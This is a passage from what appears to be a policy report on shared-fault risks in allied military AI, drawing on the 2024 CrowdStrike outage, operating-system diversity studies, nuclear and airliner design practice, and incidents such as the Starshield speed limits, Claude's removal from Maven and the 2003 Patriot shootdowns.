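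CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file crashed about 8.5 million machines in those 78 minutes. Microsoft attributed the breadth of the disruption to CrowdStrike's use by large enterprises that run many critical services.

Withdrawing the file stopped new crashes but didn't repair the machines that already had it. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that these machines kept crashing and restarting. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes the remedy, which was to start a machine in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows, and delete the file. The number of Windows machines online with Falcon did not return to about 99 per cent of its usual level until 29 July, ten days later.

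Macs and Linux machines were unaffected, and so were Windows machines that were offline during the 78 minutes or running a version of Falcon from before February. Customers who had stayed one version behind as a precaution were not protected, because that setting applied to the program but not to the small files.

The outage supports the premise that identical copies fail together, and the survival of the Macs and Linux machines supports the case for variety. But CrowdStrike's software was not dominant in the ordinary sense, since the outage affected so few Windows machines. The outage was serious because CrowdStrike had a large share of the machines that important services ran on. The supplier's own update system delivered the fault to every affected computer, so it did not need to spread from one to another. An alliance could therefore suffer the same kind of failure from a product that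 few people outside it have heard of.

The 50 per cent limit would have helped an organization that ran half its machines on Linux. It would not have limited CrowdStrike's share of the Windows half, because it applies to operating systems, not the security products installed on them. Allies that want to limit what they share would have to count shared components at every layer.

CrowdStrike has since introduced staged updates for the small files. Each file goes to a test group and then to larger and larger groups of customers. The company pauses after each step to collect data and can withdraw the file at any point. Customers can also decide when and where to install the files. If a first group of 1 per cent had run the July file for the same 78 minutes, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. However, customers in the last group wait longer for protection against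 a new attack. Allies would face the same trade-off when updating their shared model to recognize a new decoy.

### How many flaws different systems share

Mixing operating systems helps only if they have different flaws. *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) checked this for 11 server operating systems, using 2,270 security flaws recorded in a US government database between 1994 and 2011. The table gives some of the results.

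| Pair of systems | Flaws in the first | Flaws in the second | Flaws in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 | 334 | 282 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 | 444 | 66 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD (related systems) | 153 | 279 | 57 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 426 | 444 | 17 |
| OpenBSD and Windows 2003 | 153 | 560 | 2 |
| Debian and Windows 2008 | 213 | 334 | 0 |

Common ancestry has the most effect on how many flaws two operating systems share. Windows 2008 shared 84 per cent of its recorded flaws with the version before it and none with Debian, so an organization that kept two generations of Windows as a precaution would have gained little. When Garcia and colleagues considered servers stripped of application programs and counted only flaws that an attacker could use over a network, 18 of the 55 possible pairs of operating systems had no flaw in common.

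The flaws that affected the most systems were often in the parts that let computers communicate. One flaw in the handling of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, affected six of the 11 systems. Of the seven network flaws that affected four or more systems, three involved TCP, and all three let an attacker disrupt a machine but not read or alter its data. Systems that must work together may therefore share some flaws however much they otherwise differ. But Garcia and colleagues point out that operating systems often reuse one another's TCP code, so the protocol itself only partly explains the shared flaws.

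They also tested whether past records can guide a purchase. Using flaws reported up to 2009, they picked sets of four operating systems that had shared few flaws. For the stripped-down servers, the systems in each chosen set shared none in 2010 and 2011. This support is weaker than it looks, because almost all the flaws shared in those two years were between versions of Windows, and nearly any set with only one version of Windows would have passed.

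These are counts of reported flaws, not of successful attacks. Two systems can share a flaw that needs a different attack on each, so the counts may overstate the risk that one attack would work on both. Garcia and colleagues also found signs that the database did not list every system a flaw affected, which would make the counts understate that risk. They cite a study by Rajnovic in which 21 per cent of 2,356 security notices concerned more than one vendor. That study covered all kinds of product, including applications that a careful administrator would remove from a server.

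### The case for a single well-defended system

Critics of the 2003 report argued that variety also creates security problems. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) accepted that a mixed set of desktop computers might be less exposed to one overwhelming attack, but pointed out that staff would have to watch for flaws in every system. Bruce Schneier, who had co-written the 2003 report, came to agree with much of this criticism in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He argued that one operating system that experts have locked down is far more secure than two that less expert staff have set up.

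There may also be too few alternatives. Bradner (2004) estimated that an organization using ten unrelated operating systems would have only about a tenth of its machines at risk from one flaw, but doubted that anyone could find more than three. Schneier concluded that two systems are little better than one, comparing them with South American potatoes, which are resilient because there are hundreds of varieties. But a headquarters that keeps half its computers running is much better off than one that loses them all.

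The most careful reply came from a workshop that the US Air Force requested in 2007, when it was about to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop's findings are in a report by Fred Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, with slides written jointly with Ken Birman. They divide attacks into three kinds, and a monoculture affects each differently:

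- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone has set up a machine. A monoculture helps here, because experts can design one safe configuration for everybody.
- Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, since one error exposes every machine.
- Trust attacks use one captured machine to reach others that trust it. Variety makes these easier, because the attacker can pick whichever system has a usable flaw.

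Suppose a network trusts all its machines, and each operating system has a one-in-ten chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. With one system, the attacker gets in 10 per cent of the time. With two unrelated systems, the attacker gets in 19 per cent of the time, and may then reach the rest of the network because it trusts the compromised machines. A coalition whose members accept one another's messages without checking them faces much the same risk.

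The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead with its monoculture but add artificial diversity. Windows Vista, for example, loaded parts of the operating system at random places in memory, so an attack that relied on finding something at a fixed address would probably crash the program instead of taking control of it. Birman and Schneider warned that this defence works only some of the time and turns break-ins into outages, which is a serious drawback for command and control. They still concluded, in the abstract of *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), that a monoculture with automated diversity is "a very sensible defense".

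The workshop's advice depends on configuration mistakes being the main weakness. Participants believed they were but had no data, and suggested that the US National Security Agency (NSA) could check. They also expected attackers to turn to technology and trust attacks once the easy mistakes were gone. The advice therefore suits an organization with badly configured computers better than one that has already fixed them.

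Identical copies of a program can also protect one another. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed in *Application Communities* that many copies share the work of watching for flaws and attacks, and warn the rest when one detects a problem. The warning is useful because the copies are the same, but it comes too late if the problem reaches all of them at once, as the CrowdStrike file nearly did.

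### The outages of November 2026

The US government said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages in November 2026 were linked or that an attacker had caused them, although the month's run of failures looked as if it had a common cause. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists a worldwide Microsoft outage on 11 November and a halt to flights across the United States on the 13th. United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase had trouble on the 16th, followed by Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the NSA on the 17th.

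The explanations differ. Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer. JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug, and Apple cited an internal update. The halt to flights came from mismatched equipment, not from monoculture. According to the Associated Press' *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026), incompatible routers flooded the Federal Aviation Administration's network with messages. *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* (Ryan, 2026) reports that L3Harris, the contractor, has asked for a change to the software.

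Unrelated failures cluster more often than people expect. Suppose 150 organizations are large enough for their outages to make the news, and each has one outage a year at a random time. An average week will have about three outages, but the chance that at least one week will have seven or more is roughly three in four.

Some of the outages may still be loosely connected. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the NSA's outage on the patching that followed an alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language used on many websites. AI had helped find the flaws, and many organizations were rushing to fix them. Rushed patching could raise the failure rate across all of them, even if no two shared a fault.

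Failures far apart in time can also share a cause, because a defect can be present long before it causes a failure. CrowdStrike's mismatch went unnoticed from February to July, and Microsoft's defect apparently for months. If three allies' systems fail in the same week, investigators should look for a component that all three contain before they assume a common cause. They should also look for one if the failures are months apart.

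### What carries over to AI models

The risks of central updates and identical copies apply directly to shared military AI. A supplier that sends a new version of a recognition model to five air forces on the same night could give all of them the same fault by morning. Staged updates would limit the damage. Related versions of a model probably share faults, as related operating systems do, so last year's version may be a poor backup for this year's. The lesson about configuration also applies, so one expert group could decide which files and commands every ally's AI agents may use, provided that the allies then check those settings as carefully as an enemy would.

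Artificial diversity transfers poorly from conventional software to AI models. Randomizing a program's location in memory helps protect it because many attacks depend on small details of how the program runs. But hostile inputs often succeed against AI models that differ in every such detail. In Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' image tests, retraining a model from a new random starting point was the least effective way to make its errors differ.

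A flaw in a model's weights also has no simple patch. CrowdStrike's engineers could find the missing value, supply it and add a check that stopped the program from reading beyond the end of its list. No single weight among a model's billions makes it mistake a rubber decoy for a real launcher, so the developer has to retrain the model and hope that the correction covers decoys that nobody has built yet. Retraining the Go program KataGo against known attacks didn't protect it from new ones. Going back to the previous version works only if the latest update introduced the fault. For some faults, it is quicker to patch the ordinary software around the model, for instance by blocking a command that a backdoor uses.

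Staged updates work only if someone notices the failure at an early stage. A crashed computer is obvious within minutes, but an update that made a sonar model worse at detecting one class of submarine could pass through every stage unnoticed unless the first ally to receive it tested it on recordings of that class.

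## How nuclear power and aviation guard against shared faults

Engineers who design reactor protection systems and airliner flight controls cannot count on noticing a shared software fault in time. They therefore assume that every copy of the software may fail at once, and work out what would still function. Allies could do the same with shared AI, even though nobody has measured how often their models fail together.

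### Dividing the system into blocks

A reactor's protection system typically has four redundant divisions, each of which monitors the reactor and can call for a shutdown. If a wire breaks in one division, the others carry on. A programming error is more dangerous because all four run the same software. In 1994 Preckshot, in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a procedure for finding where such an error would leave a reactor unprotected:

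1. Divide the system into blocks. A block is the smallest part whose internal failures, including software errors, should stay inside it. It is usually a computer or a network. Two programs on one computer normally count as one block, because the operating system that separates them can fail too.
2. Decide which blocks are identical. Two blocks count as different only if the analyst can document why one fault is unlikely to affect both.
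3. Assume that all identical blocks fail together, in the most harmful way that is credible. Their outputs may have nothing to do with their inputs, and nobody notices until an accident happens. All other blocks work correctly but act on whatever signals they receive.
4. Take each accident in the plant's safety analysis and check whether something different still protects the public. In a serious accident, the radiation dose has to stay within the legal limit. In a disturbance that the plant expects to meet during its lifetime, the dose has to stay within a tenth of that limit.
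5. Repeat this for every other set of identical blocks.

The analyst never has to predict the error itself. Preckshot thought it was impossible to list every software error in a useful amount of time, and unnecessary because many different errors have the same effect. This makes the method attractive for AI models, because developers cannot list every picture that will cause a model to err.

Preckshot accepts manual action by an operator as the backup if the fault leaves the operator's displays and controls intact and the operator has enough information and time to decide, act and correct likely mistakes.

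### Six kinds of diversity

Preckshot judges whether two blocks are different by comparing them in six ways and ranking the options within each. The table gives the strongest and weakest options.

| Kind of diversity | Strongest | Weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | Different arrangements of components |
| Equipment | Fundamentally different designs from different manufacturers | Different versions of one design |
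| Function | Different physical mechanisms, such as inserting control rods and injecting boron | Different response times |
| People | Different companies | Different testers or installers |
| Signal | Different quantities sensed by different physical effects, such as pressure and neutron flux | A second set of similar sensors |
| Software | Different algorithms and program structure | Different programming languages |

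Two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer rank above one design made by two manufacturers. By the same reasoning, an ally might get more protection from two unrelated models by one company than from two companies' products built on the same base model. Preckshot also warns that two suppliers may buy the same circuit board and sell it under their own labels. Using different programming languages ranks low, which agrees with the later experiments on AI-written programs, where mixing languages helped only a little.

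Buying from another company does not by itself guard against shared faults. Preckshot would accept different computers from two makers as diverse only if their software also differed somewhat, or if the computers had somewhat different functions and sensors. A second company that has never built a protection system may also make basic mistakes that an experienced one would avoid.

The rankings come from engineering judgement. In *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, Wood, Belles and colleagues (2010) offered a way to score a system's diversity numerically. But the NRC's guidance for reviewers, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), warns that nobody has benchmarked the scores.

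### How often redundant equipment fails together

The NRC has good records of shared failures in mechanical and electrical equipment. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) uses these records to estimate β for American plants from 2006 to 2020. In groups of two to five units, about 1.3 to 1.6 per cent of failures to start, open or close on demand involved more than one unit. For failures during operation, the figure was 1.7 to 2.2 per cent.

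These values are much lower than the β of 0.1 in the earlier drone example. The definitions differ slightly, because the NRC counts failure events and the example used each force's own failures. For a pair of units, the example's definition would roughly double the NRC's figures, but they would still be well below 0.1.

To estimate β, analysts first read failure reports and judge whether several units failed from one cause at about the same time. An event counts only in part if a unit was merely degraded or the common cause is doubtful. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, give the basic formula:

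αₖ = (failure events in which exactly k units fail) / (all failure events)

β is the sum of these fractions for two or more units. Because shared failures are rare, the analysts combine the recent count with an estimate from wider and earlier experience. For pairs of motor-driven pumps that failed to start, the recent record alone gives 0.9 per cent, the wider experience gives 2.0 per cent, and the combined estimate is 1.1 per cent.

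Most shared failures do not disable the whole group. For five operating units, the estimates are 1.7 per cent for more than one failing and 0.14 per cent for all five failing. The beta-factor model assumes every shared failure disables all units, so it would overstate the chance of losing all five by a factor of about twelve.

Failures caused by something outside the equipment are more likely to be shared. When extreme conditions clogged the moving screens that filter a plant's cooling water, the estimate for a pair was 15 per cent. A decoy is more like the debris on those screens than like a worn bearing, because it also comes from outside and can reach every unit. If a coalition had to borrow one of these estimates, 15 per cent would probably be safer than 2 per cent, though neither comes from AI systems.

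There is no comparable figure for software. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) cites an earlier review of 97 digital failures from 2005 to 2015, of which 18 (19 per cent) were confirmed or potential common-cause events. The share among all digital failures may be lower, because the review used reports that plants must file only for events important to safety, and a shared failure is more likely to qualify than an isolated one.

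Liu and colleagues conclude that the records can't yet support routine estimates. The records often omit which device failed, why it failed and how many times it had worked. In a broader industry database, 61 per cent of software-related failures had no known cause. An alliance that wanted to estimate β for its own models should record how many pictures each model examined and why it made mistakes, preferably from the first day of service.

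### The current American policy and the industry's objection

In 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that if a shared software failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different way to perform that function, or another function that would protect the reactor. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) asked the commissioners to let some plants go without a different automatic backup if a risk analysis supported it. The NRC relaxed the policy in May 2023.

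The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* still requires an applicant to analyse each shared failure it postulates. The applicant may then show that the plant can prevent the failure or limit its effects, or that the failure matters little to the overall risk. Methods other than diversity are acceptable if the applicant justifies them. If the failure is significant and the other methods are inadequate, the plant must have a diverse backup. The main control room must also have separate displays and controls that let operators start critical safety functions by hand, unless the applicant proposes an equally safe alternative.

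The nuclear industry has long objected that diversity adds complexity and new faults. Staff have to maintain and understand two systems, and the backup can start safety equipment unnecessarily. Some evidence supports this objection. Liu and colleagues attribute 19 unexpected reactor shutdowns between 2016 and 2023 to digital failures, and each extra digital system could cause more. They also cite studies by the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, which found that hardware faults, human error and poor procedures caused more problems in safety systems than design flaws did.

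However, a few decades of records are little help in estimating the risk of a total failure that might happen once in a thousand years. The NRC also warns its reviewers that engineers cannot fully test most digital systems, so a design defect can pass every check. The 2023 policy looks like a sensible compromise for reactors, whose owners have detailed risk estimates. Allies have no such estimates for their AI, so the older and simpler rule would probably suit them better.

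### Dissimilar computers in airliners

Airliners need diversity even more than reactors do, because a pilot can't shut the aircraft down and wait. On the Airbus A320, two computers of one type and three of another control pitch and roll. Different manufacturers built the two types, one with Motorola processors and the other with Intel. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel that run separate software, so there are four programs in all. If the two channels disagree, the computer switches itself off and another takes over. If every computer fails, the pilots can still control the rudder and the tailplane's angle mechanically.

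Boeing's 777 has three main flight computers, each with three processors of different makes, from Intel, Motorola and AMD. All nine processors run the same program, translated for each make by a different compiler. This protects against a faulty chip or compiler, but a mistake in the original program reaches all nine. The pilots can bypass the flight computers and fly through simpler electronics. Three allies that ran one AI model on three makes of chip would have the same protection against faulty chips and compilers but no bypass, and the inflatable launcher would still fool all three.

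Different computers do not help if they all receive the same wrong measurement. In November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure how steeply the wing meets the air, froze at nearly the same angle. The computers used the two that agreed and rejected the third, which was correct. As the aircraft sped up, the stall-protection system wrongly detected an approaching stall and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. They later disabled the protection by switching off part of the air-data system, and landed safely. A headquarters that accepts whatever two out of three allies report could likewise reject the only correct report.

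### The block method applied to a coalition

Suppose three national forces, A, B and C, are using drones to look for missile launchers. Each runs its own copy of the same platform, which puts the drones' pictures on a map. In each force, an AI model on a separate computer labels the pictures. A's and B's models come from one base model, and C's comes from another. The forces send all reports to each other and to a joint headquarters over one satellite link.

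The coalition wants at least one force to recognize any real launcher and warn the others. It also wants to avoid striking the wrong place, so the headquarters acts only when two forces report the same launcher. The table shows what happens if each set of identical blocks fails in the worst credible way.

| What fails | Do all three forces still get a warning? | Does the headquarters still avoid a wrong strike? |
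|---|---|---|
| First base model (A and B) | Yes, from C | No, A and B report the same decoy |
| Second base model (C) | Yes, from A or B | Yes, C alone cannot trigger a strike |
| Platform (all three copies) | No | No, every report has the same wrong position |
| Satellite link | No | Yes, no reports arrive |

A fault in the platform or the loss of the satellite link can alone disable all three forces' warnings. The second base model preserves the warning when the first one fails, but it does not prevent a wrong strike, because the first model supplies two of the three votes.

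The result also depends on the two base models being different enough to count as separate. If all three forces fine-tuned their models on one pooled set of pictures, the analyst would find it hard to document why a mislabelled batch could not cause both types of model to fail. The analyst would then have to assume that all the models fail together, which would add a third fault that stops every warning.

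Some of these weaknesses look easy to fix. If drone crews could watch the camera picture directly and reach the other forces by radio, they could still warn those forces when the platform or satellite link failed. Crews who see the picture only through the platform would not meet Preckshot's conditions for manual action. The headquarters could also require its two reports to come from different base models, so that A and B could no longer cause a strike by themselves. But if C's model then stopped recognizing launchers, the headquarters could not strike at all. Someone would have to compare the platform's map with the drone's own navigation record to catch a wrong position.

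The method ignores how often each platform fails, so it shows where a coalition is exposed but not how likely a failure is. A staff officer could still draw up this table in an afternoon if the allies told one another which base models they use.

### NATO's secondary systems

Kunertova (2026) gives NATO similar advice in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The report recommends that NATO assume outages will happen, map its physical and digital dependencies to find single points of failure, keep backup systems that its forces have rehearsed using, and spread its data centres over more places. This advice draws on interviews, a closed workshop and invented scenarios, so it is expert opinion and not a measurement of what works.

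For the invented coalition, this advice would deal well with the satellite link. Its emphasis on rehearsal is particularly useful, because a crew that has never passed a target by radio may not manage it in time. Spreading the data centres would protect against a missile or a power cut, but not against a fault in the first base model, since a second data centre with the same model would return the same wrong label.

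Kunertova does not specify that the secondary systems must differ from the main ones, which is the central requirement of the nuclear method. Other parts of the report come closer by recommending diversifying early-warning systems, vetting the data that goes into AI, and training troops to question its outputs in exercises with false or missing data. To combine the two approaches, NATO could add each system's base model and training data to its map of dependencies and rehearse with a backup that uses a different model and different data.

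### Fixed functions and an adapting enemy

A reactor protection system has a short list of jobs that rarely changes, and the safety analysis lists the accidents it must handle. Military staffs find new uses for a platform every month, and developers often update its models. A table like the one above could be out of date after the next update. A reactor can also shut down and keep cooling, which is a fairly safe state. A force under attack that stops acting on AI reports may avoid a wrong strike but lose an airbase.

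The bigger difference is that an enemy can deliberately defeat the backup. The NRC's guidance on common-cause failure covers only hidden design defects, not attacks. Preckshot's procedure assumes that one set of identical blocks fails at a time, which is reasonable for accidents. An enemy can put out a decoy that fools the first base model and jam the satellite link in the same hour, so a coalition should also test pairs of failures. With the original equipment, those two failures would leave C able to recognize a real launcher but unable to warn anyone.

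The measured values of β apply even less well to shared military AI. They come from equipment that failed by accident under fairly steady conditions, whereas repeated attacks on one shared weakness would raise β until the allies changed something.

Secrecy matters more for allied militaries than it does in preventing most reactor accidents, because an enemy, unlike a flood, can watch an exercise and learn which radio frequencies the allies use when the satellite link goes down. The allies still need to rehearse, so they would benefit from having more than one backup and practising some of them out of the enemy's sight.

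## Failures in allied forces, from shared systems and from incompatible ones

As of early December 2026, no single AI model's error is publicly known to have affected several allied forces at once. Allies have suffered failures in other things they shared, including a satellite service, an engine part and an air-defence missile. They have also been harmed because they shared too little to communicate or to tell friend from enemy. Buying different systems protects against shared faults but can make communication harder, so an alliance needs to know how much harm each problem has caused.

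### A speed limit on Ukraine's satellite link

On the night of 13 October 2026, Ukrainian crews began losing their satellite connections to drones in flight. They were using Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink internet service, because ordinary Starlink terminals on drones work only up to about 160 km/h. That is too slow for some missions, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* reports that the units received no warning and had to cancel combat missions.

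Within days the Starlink connection worked again on moving equipment, but only up to about 160 km/h. On 24 October the Ukrainian defence ministry measured stable links at more than 400 km/h and declared the service fully restored, as Ravid reported in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (2026).

The speed limit returned in the second week of November. President Volodymyr Zelensky said it was 161 km/h (100 miles per hour) and affected the whole front line and the Russian-occupied areas (Reuters, *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences*, 2026). A Ukrainian official described limitations of 10 per cent on the first day and 50 per cent on the second, and said that all missions were failing by the third (Ravid, *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again*, 2026). The official presumably meant missions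 that need the higher speed, since slower drones could still connect.

Ukraine usually shoots down Russian strike drones while they are still over occupied territory, as Hourani explains in *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack* (2026). Interceptors that lose their link above 161 km/h cannot catch jet-powered drones. Ukrainian forces had to rely on later lines of defence, and Zelensky said some Russian drones had hit their targets.

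Nobody has accepted responsibility for the November limit, and there are conflicting explanations for the one in October. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, first said that the US government decides such limits, then that his company had enforced its own terms (Zoria, 2026, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*). Musk complained that Ukraine had used Starlink, a commercial service, for offensive strikes (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*). That complaint doesn't explain a limit on Starshield, a military service that Ukraine receives through an agreement with the US government. President Trump denied that the White House was involved. Zelensky suspected retaliation for Ukraine's refusal to stop attacking Russian oil refineries.

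In November SpaceX denied making any change, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Says 100% of Missions Are Failing Under Starshield Restrictions*. The company told Ukraine's defence ministry that the problem was technical. Zelensky replied that his forces tested the link in different directions every day and always got the same result. A cut-off at 100 miles per hour twice in a month looks more like a setting than a random fault, but it doesn't show who chose the setting or whether someone applied it by mistake.

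By 27 November the service was working normally over territory Ukraine held, but the limit remained over occupied areas, according to 24 Канал's *"Положительные сигналы" из США* (2026), which relays a BBC interview with Zelensky. He compared his enquiries to ping-pong because each side he asked said the other was responsible.

Ukraine lost part of a service, as the three air forces did in the earlier example of a power failure at their data centre, and its crews noticed at once. No AI model made a mistake. The limit reached Ukrainian units along the entire front within days because they all depended on one supplier. The reports mention no disruption to anyone else's forces, so this was not a case of several allies failing together.

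Something similar could happen to an AI model that allies use through its supplier's servers. The speed limit affected only fast equipment, so a test on a parked vehicle would not have detected it. A supplier could likewise block one use of a model, such as choosing targets, while the model continued to summarize documents normally. An ally would need a substitute from a different company. Ukraine's most obvious substitute, ordinary Starlink, also came from SpaceX and had the same speed limit.

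### Palantir's assurance about Maven

The October restrictions alarmed European officials who already worried about depending on American technology. Louis Mosley, Palantir's executive vice-president for the UK and Europe, told Gray that NATO's Maven had "no kill switches". He said that neither Palantir nor the US government could "reach in and switch it off", and that many customers already ran the company's software without its staff.

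The claim is plausible because the two products work differently. Starshield's messages travel over SpaceX's satellites, so the company can limit the service at any time. Software on a customer's own computers keeps running unless someone can access those computers or the software needs a licence that expires. But Mosley represents the seller, and neither Palantir nor NATO has published an independent inspection confirming the claim.

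Even if the assurance is entirely true, it covers less than a commander might want. It does not guarantee future updates or repairs, and a platform that stops receiving them becomes less useful as sensors and threats change. It also does not address the AI models on the platform, which other companies supply. Like national control in general, it does not prevent shared errors.

### A model withdrawn during a war

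The United States has already had to remove a model from Maven. US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the platform to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic that ended with Claude's removal.

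The dispute was about which uses the Pentagon's AI contracts would permit, not about errors in the AI. The Pentagon wanted to allow any lawful use, while Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. The next day, on the eve of the war, Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would punish the company.

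Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon said no supplier should "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use, as O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (2026).

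The 180 days ran out on 2 September. On 11 September the department still planned to finish moving its classified work to other models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). It had stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to a Korean summary of BBC reporting (정, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026). The summary attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained the model.

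Removing Claude therefore took about seven months, although the supplier was willing to help. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep supplying models and engineering support at nominal cost for as long as the transition required and the government allowed (Amodei, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). If engineers had instead found a dangerous blind spot in Claude in March, the Pentagon would have had to choose between using a faulty model for months and doing without it during a war. A coalition might take even longer, because each member would have to test and approve the replacement.

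The courts have not settled the matter. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

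No public report describes an allied force that lost a capability because of the designation. NATO has named Mistral and Meta as sources of language models for its version of Maven, so it may never have relied on Claude. Amodei read the Pentagon's letter as covering only work done directly under the department's contracts, which would leave other governments free to use Claude.

The dispute could still affect allies through their suppliers. Lockheed Martin, which sells to many allied governments, said it would look to other providers of language models. It expected little disruption because no part of its work depended on a single provider. A contractor that did depend on one model might replace it in the American version of a product, then find a separate version for other customers too expensive to maintain. An ally would then get a different model, with different mistakes, because of a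 dispute it had no part in.

### One engine part in a shared aircraft

A defect in one component can stop aircraft in several countries, as happened with the F-35 fighter in 2018. On 28 September a US Marine Corps F-35 crashed in South Carolina. On 11 October the US services and their international partners suspended F-35 flights to inspect a fuel tube in every aircraft's engine. Britain and Israel were among the partners that paused flying, although Britain continued some flights.

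The US Government Accountability Office later reported that a manufacturing defect had caused the tube to rupture and the engine to lose power. The programme identified 117 aircraft with the same type of tube. Mechanics replaced the suspect tubes and cleared the other aircraft as they inspected them. By 15 October more than 80 per cent of the operational fleet could fly again.

The aircraft shared a fault, but only one crashed, and the owners chose to ground the others. Sharing a design helped because every country learned of the fault from one country's accident, and a single investigation identified what to replace. Countries with unrelated fighters would have kept most of their aircraft flying that week but would have learned nothing useful about their own engines from the crash.

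To respond to an AI fault in a similar way, allies would need to be able to identify which products use the faulty model, as the F-35 programme identified which aircraft had one type of tube.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The closest military precedent for a shared AI error is the Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 Iraq war. Its software classified objects from their radar tracks and recommended whether to fire. On 23 March, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

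The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were too broad for the threats in Iraq. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

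Two electronic checks should have prevented the mistake. Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio challenge to show they are friendly. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed without warning the crew. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler check that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had only limited contact with its headquarters and could not see the wider air picture.

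In the F/A-18 case, American investigators found that the Patriot system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later examined Patriot's performance across the war and criticized the unreliable electronic identification, the poor links between air-defence units, and a largely automatic way of operating that taught crews to trust the software. Operating this way suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot units in this war faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

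By the board's count, up to 40 American Patriot units and 22 from four other countries took part. Any unit with the same software and settings would presumably have misclassified the Tornado if it had seen the same track. But only the battery near the Tornado's route could fire at it, so the shared rule caused only one shootdown. A fault in a shared AI model could do more harm if several headquarters gave their copies the same satellite picture.

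Kane and Chaudhry use the Patriot as a warning about language models, which have had far less testing and do many more jobs. The comparison is fair for operators, since both kinds of system can present a confident answer with little time to question it. But a fault would be harder to find in a language model, because it has no list of classification criteria like the one the British board read for the Patriot and found too broad.

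The Tornado case is also an example of too little commonality. A working link, a loaded code or a functioning transponder might have stopped the crew from firing, even with the faulty rule still in the software. Giving each country a different air-defence system would not have supplied any of these.

### Radios in Grenada and Kosovo

Poor communication hampered the United States' invasion of Grenada in October 1983, which involved units from all the US armed services and a small Caribbean contingent. The services had not coordinated their radio frequencies properly, and some of their equipment was incompatible. Marines in the north of the island could not talk by radio to Army Rangers in the south, and soldiers had trouble calling for support from Navy ships. According to a popular story with several versions, one soldier used an ordinary telephone to call the United States for help.

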